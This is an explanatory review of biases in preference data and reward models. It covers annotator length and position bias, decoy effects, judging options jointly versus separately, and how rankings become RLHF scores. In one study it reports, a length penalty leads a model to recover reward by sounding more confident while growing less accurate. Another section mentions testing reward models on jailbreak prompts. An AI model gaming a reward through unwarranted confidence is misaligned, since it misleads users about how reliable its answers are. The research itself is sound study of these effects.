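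Ferrara and colleagues prove that a developer can learn from annotators' choices how their biases differ, but not how large the biases are on average. Suppose length adds nothing to quality, and two annotators have biases of 0.5 and 1.5 toward long responses. They would make the same choices if length added 0.5 to quality and their biases were 0 and 1. The developer can't distinguish these cases by collecting more choices, and so has to decide how much of the shared preference for length to count as bias, or get other evidence about quality.

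By default, BA-DPO tends to keep the feature about as common as it was before training. This worked well for the signatures, removing 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused. The right answer was clear in that case because a name should not affect quality.

With the real annotators in MultiPref, ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's responses from an average of 289 tokens to 385. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase, and a similar share with a larger model. We can't tell whether half was the right amount, since some of the longer responses may have been better. The version with a separate bias for each annotator did no better than a version with one shared bias. The model isn't given the identity of the annotator who will read its response, so it can only learn the bias they share.

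The researchers also checked whether the trained models predicted annotators' choices better when the two responses differed in length than when they were similar. With ordinary DPO, the small model did 13 percentage points better on pairs that differed in length, which suggests that it had learned to use length. BA-DPO reduced this difference to between 0 and 2 points. Park and colleagues' penalty removed more of the extra length but pushed the difference to −4 points. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the penalty overcorrected and created a preference for short responses.

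### When a correction creates another bias

A correction can also strengthen a bias toward some other feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this in May 2026 by training a small language model with a reward model and a length penalty. The strongest penalty took 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each strength and got these average results:

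| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made the responses shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was right. The penalty must have caused these changes, because training without it did not change confidence or accuracy.

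One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. "The capital is Canberra" is shorter than "I think the capital is Canberra, but I'm not certain." A length penalty favors the first version, and so do reward models that give hedged answers lower scores. As the model loses the reward it used to get for length, it can recover some of that reward by sounding more certain.

The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the drop in accuracy, which was much larger than the rise in confidence. Accuracy may have fallen because the shorter answers left out useful steps or facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the model's tendency to give in to users did not change by a statistically significant amount. Lamparth and colleagues used only one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may be very different with other models.

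Ferrara and colleagues found a similar side effect in MultiPref. When they used Park and colleagues' length penalty at its published strength, the small model's responses shrank to 138 tokens, and the share with formatting such as headings and lists rose to 70%, from 62% under ordinary DPO. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the share was 63%, so the side effect may appear mainly when developers penalize length too heavily.

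Developers can easily miss such changes if they test a correction only on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues reexamined a published method for removing the correlation between length and reward. Across all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter ones, and three of these had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

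Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the testers know every response's real quality. The outcome depends on what the language model writes after training, and two models can respond differently to the same corrected reward. The researchers found that none of 30 published studies of corrections had measured everything needed to rule out these problems.

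They recommend training with the corrected reward, using at least two different starting models, and then checking the new responses for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. These features need checking together because they are often related. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement as well as confidence, though it did not in the training experiment. These checks can only find biases toward features that someone has thought to measure.

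## Distortions that comparison itself introduces

Annotators can favor long or confident responses whether they score or compare them. Other errors appear mainly when people see several items together. Annotators may reverse their ranking of two responses when the responses swap places on the screen, when a third response is added, or when they see the two side by side after judging each alone.

The standard in this section is consistency: a person should rank two items in the same order however a researcher presents them. If the order changes, at least one of the judgments is wrong, but it isn't always the one made by comparing the items.

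### First or second place

Position bias is a tendency to favor an item because of where it appears. It works like an item-specific bias, except that the bonus goes to whichever item is in the favored position. Suppose summary A is worth 6 points, summary B is worth 5, and appearing first adds 1.5. B wins 6.5 to 6 when it comes first, but loses 7.5 to 5 when A comes first.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four LLM judges compare 12 AI systems with the same baseline model on 24 prompts, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On average, a system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when its response came first. A system that won 55% of the time overall would win about 59% when shown first and 51% when shown second. For one system the difference was 25 points, which is large enough that a system with a 55% overall win rate would win fewer than half of its comparisons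 when shown second.

These differences are large compared with published improvements in win rate, which had a median of 7.0 points across 53 comparisons. Showing every system in the same place against the same rival cancels only part of the bias, because its size varied from system to system. Only about 16% of the relevant papers in Anand's audit controlled the order.

Whether a judge favors the first or second answer depends on the model and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge chose the first answer on 72% of questions and another on 59%, though the 59% could be due to chance. The judges in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) favored the second response. They agreed with people 63% of the time when the response people preferred came first and 69% when it came second. The second response is closer to the instructions at the end of the prompt, which may help a model that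 struggles with long texts.

Even a single model's position bias can vary. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model for making choices, in two studies. Jev favored the second statement in one study and had almost no overall preference for either position in the other, but swapping the order changed about 9% of its choices in both. Repeating a request without swapping changed only 1.4%, so random error explains little of the effect of swapping. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap.

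Models can favor the first option even when it isn't labeled "A", so a preference for that letter doesn't fully explain the bias. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a model that picked the best of several images. With random codes in place of letters, the model still picked the first image 52% of the time, when an even split would have given 28%. The bias appeared whether or not the model had to rank all the images.

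The evidence about people is less clear. The painting experts described earlier chose the painting labeled A more often than the one labeled B, but A may have been the better painting more often. *PerSo* (2026) also reports how often people chose each position, but the correct answer usually came second, so these figures don't isolate position bias.

### A third option that changes the order

In the attraction effect, adding a third option, called a decoy, changes which of the two original options people prefer. The decoy is worse than one of them in every respect but better than the other in at least one. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) cites a 1982 paper by Huber and colleagues for the effect and shows how ranking the options on each quality could produce it.

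Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is clearer. An annotator ranks them on each quality, gives each response one point for every response it beats, and weights accuracy points by 0.4 and clarity points by 0.6. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6, so B wins. Now suppose the annotator also ranks response C, which is less accurate than A but more accurate than B, and less clear than both. A beats two responses on accuracy and one on clarity, so it gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. B beats none on accuracy and two on clarity, so it gets 1.2. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

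*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) suggests that the effect comes from attention. Because A is so obviously better than C, noticing C reminds people of A and makes them more likely to consider it. Standard models of random choice can't produce this effect, because in them adding an option can take choices away from A but can't give it more. A reward model has a similar limitation, since it gives A the same score whatever else the annotator saw.

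*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested the decoy effect by asking language models to choose between job candidates. The models chose a candidate more often when the researchers added another who was clearly worse than that candidate but not clearly worse than the rival. Adding someone worse than both had little influence, as in experiments with people. The effect depends on the decoy's exact qualities, and in some human experiments a poorly chosen decoy had no effect or the opposite one.

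A similar option can also take choices away from the one it resembles. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Jev sorted texts into categories, and the researchers added a category similar to a wrong answer. Jev then chose that wrong answer less often relative to the right one, whereas the attraction effect would have made Jev choose it more often. The attraction effect may not have appeared because the new category resembled the wrong answer without necessarily being worse in every respect.

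Replacing one response in a set can also change the order of the others. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) showed responses A, B and C to two Llama 3 models, then replaced C with D. This reversed the models' ordering of A and B in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced response came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. The pairs a developer extracts from a full ranking may therefore depend on which other responses the annotator ranked.

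### Choices that form a cycle

Showing two responses at a time keeps a third from influencing the choice, but separate choices can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles can arise when different qualities decide different pairs, or when people ignore small differences, as they seemed to do with lotteries. Tripathi and colleagues tested the same Llama 3 models on sets of three responses and found violations of transitivity in 10.8% of samples for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger one.

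Random error could produce this many violations. Suppose a judge's hidden scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of such sets of three comparisons would produce a cycle even though the hidden scores are transitive. Researchers would have to repeat the same comparisons to find out whether a cycle reflects a stable pattern.

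### Judging together and judging apart

People can also order two items differently depending on whether they see them together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe an experiment in which people imagined hiring a programmer who could use a language called KY. The candidates differed in experience and in their average university grade, on a scale up to 5. People said how much they would pay:

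| | 70 KY programs, grade of 3.0 | 10 KY programs, grade of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

This reversal differs from the earlier ones between prices and choices because everyone named a salary. Hsee and colleagues attribute it to how easily people can judge each feature on its own. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but few people know whether 70 KY programs is a lot. When students see the two candidates together, they can tell that one has seven times as much experience, so they give experience more weight.

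The effect depends on what people already know. Suppose one applicant scored 610 on an entrance exam and another scored 590. Someone who sees only one applicant and knows the average is 500 will probably think well of whichever one they see. If the average is 600, the first seems good and the second bad. Someone who sees both can put the first ahead without knowing the average.

Comparing options sometimes leads to better judgments than evaluating them separately. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it was at least as useful, and people who saw both sets preferred it.

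In other cases, comparison changes people's answer, but neither answer is clearly wrong. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier study of a dispute between neighbors. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements separately, 71% found the second more acceptable. Comparison drew attention to the extra $100, while the inequality was easy to notice either way. Which settlement someone should prefer depends on how much she cares about equality.

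### When comparison reduces stereotyping

Comparison can help when it draws attention to a feature that should matter. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012), 554 college students acted as employers. The candidates were other students who had already completed two rounds of a math or word-search task. Each employer saw the first-round score and sex of either one candidate or a man and a woman together, and could then choose a candidate or take someone at random. Employers earned more if the person they hired had done well in the second round.

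Candidates had scored 9 or 10 in the first round, and employers knew that the average was 10. Sex did not predict how well people did in the second round. In the math task, employers still favored men when they saw one candidate at a time:

| Candidate | Chosen when seen alone | Chosen when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the lower-scoring candidate when they saw one person, and about 8% did when they saw two. Part of this drop occurred because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two. But choosing at random would have lowered the rate only from 50% to 33%, so the extra option can't explain the whole drop to 8%.

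Bohnet and colleagues suggest that employers relied on stereotypes when they had no other candidate for comparison. A second candidate made the one-point difference in scores easier to notice and could also give employers evidence against the stereotype. When the researchers tested both changes at once, only the greater weight on performance was statistically significant. One candidate in every pair had a higher score, so the experiment doesn't show whether sex would decide between candidates with equal scores.

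### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Comparison can also give more weight to features that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues had four open language models judge pairs of existing chatbot responses, either by choosing or by scoring each response from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the rejected response to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judges evaluated each pair again, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten response now won:

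| Change to the rejected response | Reversals with choices | Reversals with scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The choices combined both presentation orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference. Some rewrites may have been better in other ways, since the prompts were open-ended and some of the original responses came from weak models. But the judges saw the same rewrites under both methods, and choices changed almost four times as often as scores.

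### How much of the gap comes from coarse scores?

Scores may have hidden some of the bias. Suppose a judge values the preferred response at 5.2 and the rejected one at 5.0, and an assertive tone raises the rejected one to 5.4. In a direct comparison, the judge now picks the rejected response. If the judge has to give whole-number scores, both responses get a 5 with or without the assertive tone. The tone affects the judge's opinion equally in both cases, but the scores don't show it.

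The number of ties supports this explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of responses that both followed all the same formatting instructions, but one had a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A tie was the right answer, so scoring did better. But both responses deserved the top score of 7, so judges who gave that score could not add points for style.

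But rounding may not be the only cause of the ties. The paper describes each score as an average of the numbers from 1 to 7, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one. Such averages would rarely be exactly equal, and the paper does not explain how they produced so many ties.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by coarse scores. One response followed all three formatting instructions, while an assertive one broke one, two or three of them. When judges compared the two directly, the assertive tone made them much worse at choosing the correct response, especially if the assertive one broke only one or two instructions. When they scored each response separately, the tone hardly affected how often the correct one got the higher score.

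The judges probably gave an assertive tone more weight when they compared responses than when they scored them. If they had valued the responses the same way under both methods, tone would have reversed a choice only when it counted for more than the broken instructions. Scores fine enough to show the effect of breaking those instructions should then have reversed too, but they mostly did not. This result comes from two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and may not hold for current ones.

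A scale from 1 to 100 would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also count how often rewriting a response turns a loss into a tie, which does not count as a reversal in these figures.

### Reliable judges can share a bias

Anand's study gives a reason to use comparisons despite these problems. LLM judges agreed much more about which systems were better when they chose between responses than when they scored them. Adding prompts reduces errors that come from particular prompts, but it does not remove a judge's lasting preference for a particular system. With one judge, reliability therefore can't exceed

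V / (V + D),

where V measures how much the systems differ from one another and D measures how much judges disagree about particular systems. A judge who is equally harsh on every system does not increase D. For choices, V was 0.0801 and D was 0.0011, so the limit was 0.986.

The limit for scores was between 0.600 and 0.792 on four sets of prompts, with a weak judge and an outdated one included. When only the six current-generation judges were included, it rose to between 0.798 and 0.929, so the advantage of choices was smaller. The estimate for choices is also less certain because it comes from only 11 systems.

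Anand and Tripathi's team can both be right. If every judge favored assertive systems, D would also be small, because a shared bias would increase agreement, as with the painting experts.

Comparison can also make very small differences decisive. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models that judge recorded speech. They raised a recording's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare recordings favored the louder one, with an average preference of 57.8%, counting ties as half. The effect on scores was less consistent. One judge gave both recordings the same score but favored the louder one in comparisons, as we would expect with a coarse scoring scale.

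In 70.7% of comparisons, the judges also preferred a fuller sentence to a simplified one with the same meaning. Length alone did not explain this, because adding silence to the simplified recording did not make it win. Scores again showed no consistent preference.

Fifteen human listeners compared some of the same kinds of recordings. Like the models, they favored the louder one, choosing it 61.2% of the time. They chose the fuller sentences only 54.7% of the time, which could be due to chance, so the fuller wording influenced the models more than it influenced people.

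### Scores and comparisons by people

None of these three studies shows whether people resist irrelevant features better when they score than when they compare. The main results in Anand and in Tripathi and colleagues come from LLM judges, and the listeners in Huo and colleagues' study only made comparisons.

Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers comes closer to a human test. In the main experiment, 51 lawyers alternated between choosing the better answer and scoring answers against a detailed list of criteria. They put the intended better answer first 66.9% of the time when choosing and 54.2% when scoring, with ties counted as half. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

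But much of the lawyers' success in choosing was associated with length, as described earlier. They judged the lengthened answers only in pairs, so we don't know whether the list of criteria would have protected them from length bias. On individual criteria, about three quarters of score comparisons were ties, so coarse scores may again have hidden differences.

Tone can still influence people when they score responses. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study rated responses and overlooked most errors in the assertive ones. A direct test would have the same people both score and compare responses with and without an assertive tone, using a scale fine enough to show small differences.

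### What each remedy fixes

Showing each pair in both orders keeps position bias from consistently favoring one response. People may remember a pair they have already seen, so researchers can give the two orders to different annotators. The average win rate can still understate real differences. Suppose response A should beat response B 73% of the time, a score gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, and being shown first adds 2 to a response's score. A then wins 95% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second, for an average of only 61%. Averaging the score gaps, 3 and −1, gives the correct gap of 1.

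*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found this kind of shift toward an even split in language models' choices between texts. In its data, order decided about 42% of the pairs. Researchers can also keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped. In one version of the image experiment in *When the Judge Acts*, this left 46% of the prompts, and the model's advantage over random choice was more than twice as large on these. But this filter tends to remove close cases, which may be the ones that most need careful judgment. Swapping doesn't correct for biases about length or tone, because a response's length and tone are the same in either position.

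Allowing ties keeps annotators from inventing a difference when they see none. The instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tell annotators to give comparable responses equal scores and not to "force a winner." People may use this option often, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where they called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. Tripathi and colleagues' LLM judges also had this option but rarely used it, even when the responses were equally good. A tie option can't correct a judge's actual preference for the assertive response.

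Varying the set of responses helps with the attraction effect. If A beats B in one set but loses to B in another, the other responses are probably affecting the result, provided the judge gives consistent answers when the set stays the same. Averaging over many sets limits the influence of any single decoy. Pairwise choices remove the third response altogether, but they can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

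Asking about one criterion at a time keeps annotators from weighing the criteria differently from pair to pair. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators chose a winner or a tie on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, before giving an overall preference. A developer can then decide how much each quality should count. Counting the qualities on which each response wins can still produce a cycle, just as a majority vote can even when every voter's ranking is transitive.

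Asking judges about one criterion at a time doesn't remove bias within that criterion. In their experiments with formatting instructions, Tripathi and colleagues asked judges only about formatting, and the judges still favored assertive responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, position bias affected judgments of both relevance and naturalness, though it was weaker for naturalness. Developers can remove some irrelevant differences before the comparison, for example by playing all recordings at the same volume.

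Evaluators can also use comparisons only to break ties between scores. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (Dery, 2022), students scored class projects from 1 to 5 and then compared only the projects to which they had given the same score. If few scores are tied, this avoids most of the 45 comparisons that ten projects would otherwise require. Like a full ranking, it prevents cycles. If scores really are less sensitive to tone, comparison could favor an assertive response only over others with the same score.

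## What happens when rankings are turned back into scores

Ranking removes an order-preserving distortion only if the gaps between items don't matter. They do matter for a reward model, which estimates the gap between two responses from how often annotators prefer one to the other. A distortion that never changes the correct order can still change those frequencies, and therefore the reward model's scores. The standard in this section is therefore the items' true values, including the gaps between them.

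### What choices reveal about gaps

Suppose an annotator makes no random errors and always prefers response C to B and B to A. Scores of 0, 1 and 4 for A, B and C fit her choices, but so do 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 99 and 100. Her choices determine only the order of the scores, so the gaps between them could be any size. Asking her again would not narrow down the gaps, because she would give the same answers.

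*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for AI systems that act in steps. A researcher tries to infer the reward for each step from a person's comparisons of whole sequences of behavior. Even with unlimited error-free comparisons, she can't learn the scale of the rewards, and in some environments she can learn only their order and which of them are zero.

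Random errors supply some of the missing information. If people confuse close items more often than distant ones, their error rate indicates the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is 1 if people choose the higher-scoring item 73% of the time, and 3 if they choose it 95% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more about the rewards than error-free ones, but they add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data.

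In the 2015 model by Shah and colleagues, the chance of choosing one item over another depends on the gap between their scores divided by σ, the typical size of a random error. A gap of 1 with a σ of 1 therefore gives the same chance as a gap of 2 with a σ of 2. A researcher who doesn't know σ can learn that one gap is twice another, but not how large either is.

Real datasets are further from this ideal because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. The reward model has to use people's choices between other, similar responses to estimate how often they would choose each one.

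Choices between gambles could reveal the gaps between items even if an annotator's choices contained no random error. Suppose A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 4. An annotator who takes probabilities at face value would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of C and a 75% chance of A, which puts B a quarter of the way from A to C. But this method brings back probability weighting. An annotator with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weights would be indifferent when the chance of C was about 18%, so the researcher would give B a value of about 0.7 instead of 1.

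### A distortion that comes back

Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 4, but an annotator feels them as 0, 1 and 2, because excellent responses impress her less than they should. This distortion preserves the order, so a ranking without random error would remove it. Now suppose she also makes random errors when she compares the felt values. The Bradley–Terry model gives these shares of choices for the better response:

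| Comparison | True gap | Share without the distortion | Felt gap | Share with the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over bottom | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| Top over middle | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |
| Top over bottom | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% |

A reward model trained on enough of these choices will learn scores of 0, 1 and 2, up to a shift. The order is right, but the gap between the top two responses is a third of what it should be. The scores fit the choices perfectly, so a developer who checks the fit won't detect this error.

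The result is different if the random error enters before the distortion. Suppose the distortion takes the square root of each score, and the annotator overestimates the middle response by 1.25 points but judges the top one correctly. If the error comes first, she starts with 2.25 and 4, the distortion turns these into 1.5 and 2, and she still picks the top response. If the distortion comes first, it turns the true scores of 1 and 4 into 1 and 2, the error raises the 1 to 2.25, and she picks the middle response.

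When the error comes first, the distortion never changes a choice, because it keeps whichever value is higher at that moment higher. The top response beats the middle one 95% of the time, and the reward model recovers the true gap of 3. (For this to hold every time, the distortion must also preserve the order of any values that the errors push below zero.)

Turning rankings back into scores probably doesn't bring back the effects of people's habits with a rating scale. A generous marker adds her extra point when she turns an impression into a number, after most of her random errors have already entered. She skips that step if she only has to choose.

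Loss aversion is more likely to return. It can't change the order of sure sums of money, but it does change the distances between them. With the 1992 value function, the step from losing £50 to breaking even is worth 70.4, and the step from breaking even to winning £50 is worth 31.3. If people make their random errors after valuing the outcomes, they will make fewer mistakes when comparing a £50 loss with breaking even than when comparing breaking even with a £50 win. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices would then make the first gap 2.25 times as wide as the second, although both steps are £50.

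If people pick the middle response over the top one 27% of the time, they may perceive too small a difference between the two, or they may make larger random errors when judging excellent responses. Choice frequencies alone can't show which explanation is right. A researcher who knows the true values, such as the areas of circles, can at least see that the gaps between the fitted scores are wrong.

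### Who needs the gaps

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. A developer can have a language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, as Bansal and colleagues did with 64 responses at a time. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 1 and 4. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a language model to imitate this selection, and its training objective also depends only on the scores' order.

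Ordinary RLHF uses the gaps as well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the formula for where this training would end if it worked perfectly:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / γ).

The setting γ limits how far training moves the model, like β in DPO. Suppose γ is 1 and the model starts out writing the three responses equally often. The true scores of 0, 1 and 4 give them weights of 1, 2.7 and 54.6, so after training the model writes the top response 94% of the time. The distorted scores of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the model writes the top response only 67% of the time. The average true score of what the model writes falls from 3.8 to 2.9.

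Halving γ would undo a distortion that halved every score, but changing γ can't fully undo a curved distortion. Reducing γ to 1/3 correctly makes the top response 20 times as likely as the middle one, but it also makes the middle response 20 times as likely as the bottom one, when the correct ratio is 2.7.

Small gaps between scores can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training takes a long time when the responses a model is likely to write get similar scores, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly. In the example, the variance of the three scores is 2.9 with the true values and 0.7 with the distorted ones. Developers often rescale scores before training, which corrects low overall variance but not scores that are too close together relative to the rest.

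In their experiments, Razin and colleagues found cases where an imperfect reward model with widely spaced scores improved a language model more than the true reward did. The usual benchmarks would not predict this because they measure a reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it puts in the right order. A model that learned the scores 0, 1 and 2 would be just as accurate as one that learned 0, 1 and 4.

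One remedy is to discard the learned gaps. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with the response's position among the responses the language model wrote before this training, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. This number depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so the distortion disappears again, but so do the true gaps. If the model starts out writing our three responses equally often, the gap between the top and middle responses equals the gap between the middle and bottom ones.

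Wang and colleagues keep part of the gaps between scores because they think even correct Bradley–Terry scores can be the wrong thing to maximize. Suppose people prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few readers would care about the difference, but the two scores are 2.3 apart, and with γ at 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. Their transformation reduces this factor to 1.01 by compressing scores above the reference answer. As judged by a separate model, language models trained this way improved more at the same distance from their starting point. So a compressed scale can sometimes help, although a developer would presumably want to choose the compression herself.

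### Pooling annotators who disagree

So far, we have assumed that annotators share the same values and differ only in their random errors. If their values differ, a Bradley–Terry model can get the order wrong as well as the gaps between scores.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They prove that if every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data orders items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against the other items.

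Suppose five annotators rank three responses from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of the time. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these votes put B about 0.3 above A, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. Nobody made an error, and A would have scored higher if the developer had never collected comparisons with C.

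The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their rankings. If the three annotators who like A best pretend to like B least, B wins only 40% of its comparisons and C wins 50%, so A comes first. Borda counts don't always mislead, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model orders items by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each.

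They also tested what happens when annotators follow different instructions. In a public Anthropic dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of choices.

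Their alternative has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide when annotators with different aims would disagree. In the better of two versions, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the 25.1% to 13.4%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

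As with the paintings, people's choices don't show how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on their choices, it will mention the grant less often, even though a few students need the grant to afford college.

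Random errors do not restore this information when a developer pools different people's choices. Suppose one user values response A 4 points above B, and two users value B 1.5 points above A. On average, they value A a third of a point above B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first user picks A 98% of the time and each of the others picks it 18% of the time, so A wins only 45% of the choices. A gets less than half despite its higher average value because the first user can't choose it more than 100% of the time, however strongly she prefers it.

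According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), a developer could work out one person's values, up to an added constant, if she repeated her choices often enough. With only one choice from each user, this is impossible however many users there are. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and people pick the best possible response over the worst one 99% of the time. The paper proves that no method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the highest average value users could have had. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

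Losing the strength of preferences also affects a single annotator if the language model has to use one strategy for many prompts. Suppose strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three prompts, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on all three. C has the highest total, 2.7, but it never ranks first, and A has the highest Borda count. The example follows one in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025), which suggests that RLHF may discourage careful reasoning for this reason. An answer that the model has double-checked may look slightly worse than a direct answer on most questions, but much better on the few where the direct answer is wrong.

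Underweighting strong preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favoring whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The case for asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum, whose annotators stated how much they would pay for the better response, argue that developers should measure preference strength directly. They consider choice frequencies a poor substitute because these reflect how sure people are rather than how much is at stake. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would give these two improvements about the same score gap.

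The test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the stated amounts picked a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method using stated amounts did so 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

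When the researchers trained a language model on the full dataset, the advantage of using the stated amounts depended on the measure. On new pairs, the model favored the preferred response about equally often with the amounts (51.6%) and without them (51.1%). With each pair weighted by its stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't use the amounts, did better on pairs that differed mainly in style.

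But asking for amounts brings back the problems of rating scales. The annotators didn't pay, and some compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a sum of money. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put everyone on the same scale. This removes the effect of a habit of naming large sums, but also the effect of any real tendency to care more. It also can't correct the distortion when an annotator's amounts don't rise in proportion to how much they value the improvements. The study had only five annotators, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, so the results may not carry over to a larger group.

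Distorting the amounts can change which model wins, even if their order is preserved. Suppose one model makes an improvement worth 9 on one prompt, and another makes improvements worth 4 on each of two prompts. The first is better, 9 to 8. If an annotator reports the square root of each amount, the second wins, 4 to 3. Counting wins would also favor the second model, so the distorted amounts are no worse here than having no amounts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the dangerous medical error, the difference is so large that the better model still wins after taking square roots.

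Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, suggest a compromise that uses only the order of preference strengths. If an annotator says that she clearly prefers one response in the first pair and slightly prefers one in the second, their method trains the reward model to make the score gap larger for the first pair, without specifying how much larger. It compares strengths only within the same annotator, so it doesn't matter if one person says "clearly" more readily than another.

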